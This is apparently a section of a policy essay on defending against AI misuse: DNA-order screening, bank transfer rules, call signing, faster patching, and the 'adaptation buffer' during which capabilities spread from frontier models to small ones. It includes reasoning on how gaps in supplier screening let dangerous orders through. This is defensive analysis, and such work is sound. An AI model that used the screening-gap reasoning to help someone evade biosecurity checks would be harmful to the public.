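Supplier screening can be useful even before every supplier does it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order. A buyer who picks suppliers at random would then get one such order through 28% of the time, and three in a row about 2% of the time, but a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen would succeed every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave criminals unsure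 which suppliers might let an order through.

### Payments, phone calls and software updates

Fraud has a bottleneck too, because the criminal has to receive the money. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023. He also notes that a phone scam script can closely resemble an honest telemarketing script, so a filter inside the model may not be able to tell them apart. A bank has different evidence, such as a new payee, an unusual amount or an account that passes money on within minutes.

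Some rules against payment fraud apply regardless of who or what wrote the scam. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms normally split the cost, which gives the receiving firm a reason to keep fraudsters from opening accounts. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account before a customer sends a transfer.

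Phone companies can make it harder for scammers to impersonate a bank. American carriers must digitally sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks, so the receiving carrier can check whether the caller is entitled to use the number. This helps against scammers who use a cloned voice and a faked number, however good the clone is, but not against those who call from a genuine number of their own.

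For cyberattacks, the equivalent bottleneck is an unfixed software flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the internet survived earlier waves of malware because companies paid people to report flaws, tested programs automatically and distributed fixes faster. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and both attackers and defenders had them. But the adjustment was painful, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

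GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into a working attack before users receive the fix, so organisations have to install updates much sooner. This is difficult for a hospital that can't easily switch off its equipment.

### Using the lag to prepare

Frontier models usually show a dangerous ability before small ones do, and governments could use the time in between to strengthen these defences. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), where she calls the period an "adaptation buffer". Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues defined the broader aim in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) as reducing the harm expected when a given ability has spread to a given extent.

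Toner argues that a government can follow the world's best models by watching the largest training runs, which remain expensive. But keeping terrorists from getting one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, becomes harder every year as that ability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

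Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the ability spreads and why large developers usually have it first. Better training methods let more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and give each developer better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations to train today and better methods halve that figure every eight months. A developer limited to 10^25 operations will reach it in about 27 months, and one limited to 10^24 in about 53. By the time the first of these catches up, a leading developer that still uses 10^26 operations can do what would take 10^27 today, so it is likely to discover the next dangerous ability too. Open weights shorten the wait because people can download a model instead of training one.

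Compute thresholds can provide the early warning in this scheme. But the buffer helps only once someone recognises the danger, so if a strong model falls below the threshold and goes untested, part of the buffer is lost before anyone notices.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of models with new dangerous abilities, and researchers can get better at forecasting those abilities, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

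#### Is the lag long enough?

Some attackers can get a new AI ability sooner than others. Toner writes that an ability often takes only a couple of years to get from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming laptop. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available abilities at "at most a few months", since people can use large open-weight models or pay for access to closed ones.

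A skilled group can rent servers to run a large open-weight model, so its buffer ends when the first such model gains the ability. In hacking, that happened about five months after Mythos Preview. The extra time before the ability reaches a phone helps only against people who lack the money or skill to run a large model, or who fear that a cloud company will keep records of them. Phones can already run models that produce convincing scam messages and fake nude images, so no buffer remains for those harms.

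It could also get shorter. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which frontier models help researchers find more efficient training methods, which narrows the gap between frontier and small models. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking. She doubts society would cope well if several new threats arrived within a few years.

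#### Does anyone act in time?

DNA screening is a discouraging test case. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to doing so. The US government's new screening policy will take full effect about two and a half years later, and it still won't cover privately funded buyers. The 2025 order to replace the old framework, and the missed deadline that followed, used up much of that time.

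Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that the American government finds it easier to restrict a few AI companies than to build defences. Building defences requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of local organisations to spend money and work together, which the government is bad at. The executive can often restrict companies alone, and the cost falls on firms that voters already blame.

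Companies have acted faster in cybersecurity. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their software before Anthropic offered a model of that class to the public. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such efforts important but insufficient, because they do too little for the small organisations that most need help.

#### Harms that favour the attacker

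Preparation helps much more against some harms than others. The last column of the table is a judgement about who would have the advantage if governments and companies used the buffer well.

| Harm | What the attacker needs besides a model | Advantage after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | An account to receive the money | Defender, if banks can delay and trace transfers |
| Hacking through known flaws | A system without the latest fixes | Defender, where someone maintains the system |
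| Hacking through unknown flaws | A flaw the defender hasn't found | Unclear; depends on who searches first |
| Fake intimate images | A photo of the victim | Attacker, since removal comes after the harm |
| Engineered pathogen | Materials, a laboratory and practical skill | Probably the attacker, once the pathogen exists |

A user needs almost nothing beyond a photo and a phone to make a fake intimate image, so the law can do little until the image exists. The damage to a victim can be severe, but each image harms far fewer people than an epidemic would.

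Puri doubts that defensive AI would be enough against biological weapons, even if public institutions had far more computing power than the attacker. Designing and releasing a pathogen may be easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness alongside screening, and Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. These would reduce deaths, but they take years to build and can't guarantee that an outbreak stays small. If tests show that a model could substantially help a novice with a pathogen, its developer should therefore keep the weights private until those defences are in place, even if that takes much longer than the few months it might take to fix a software flaw.
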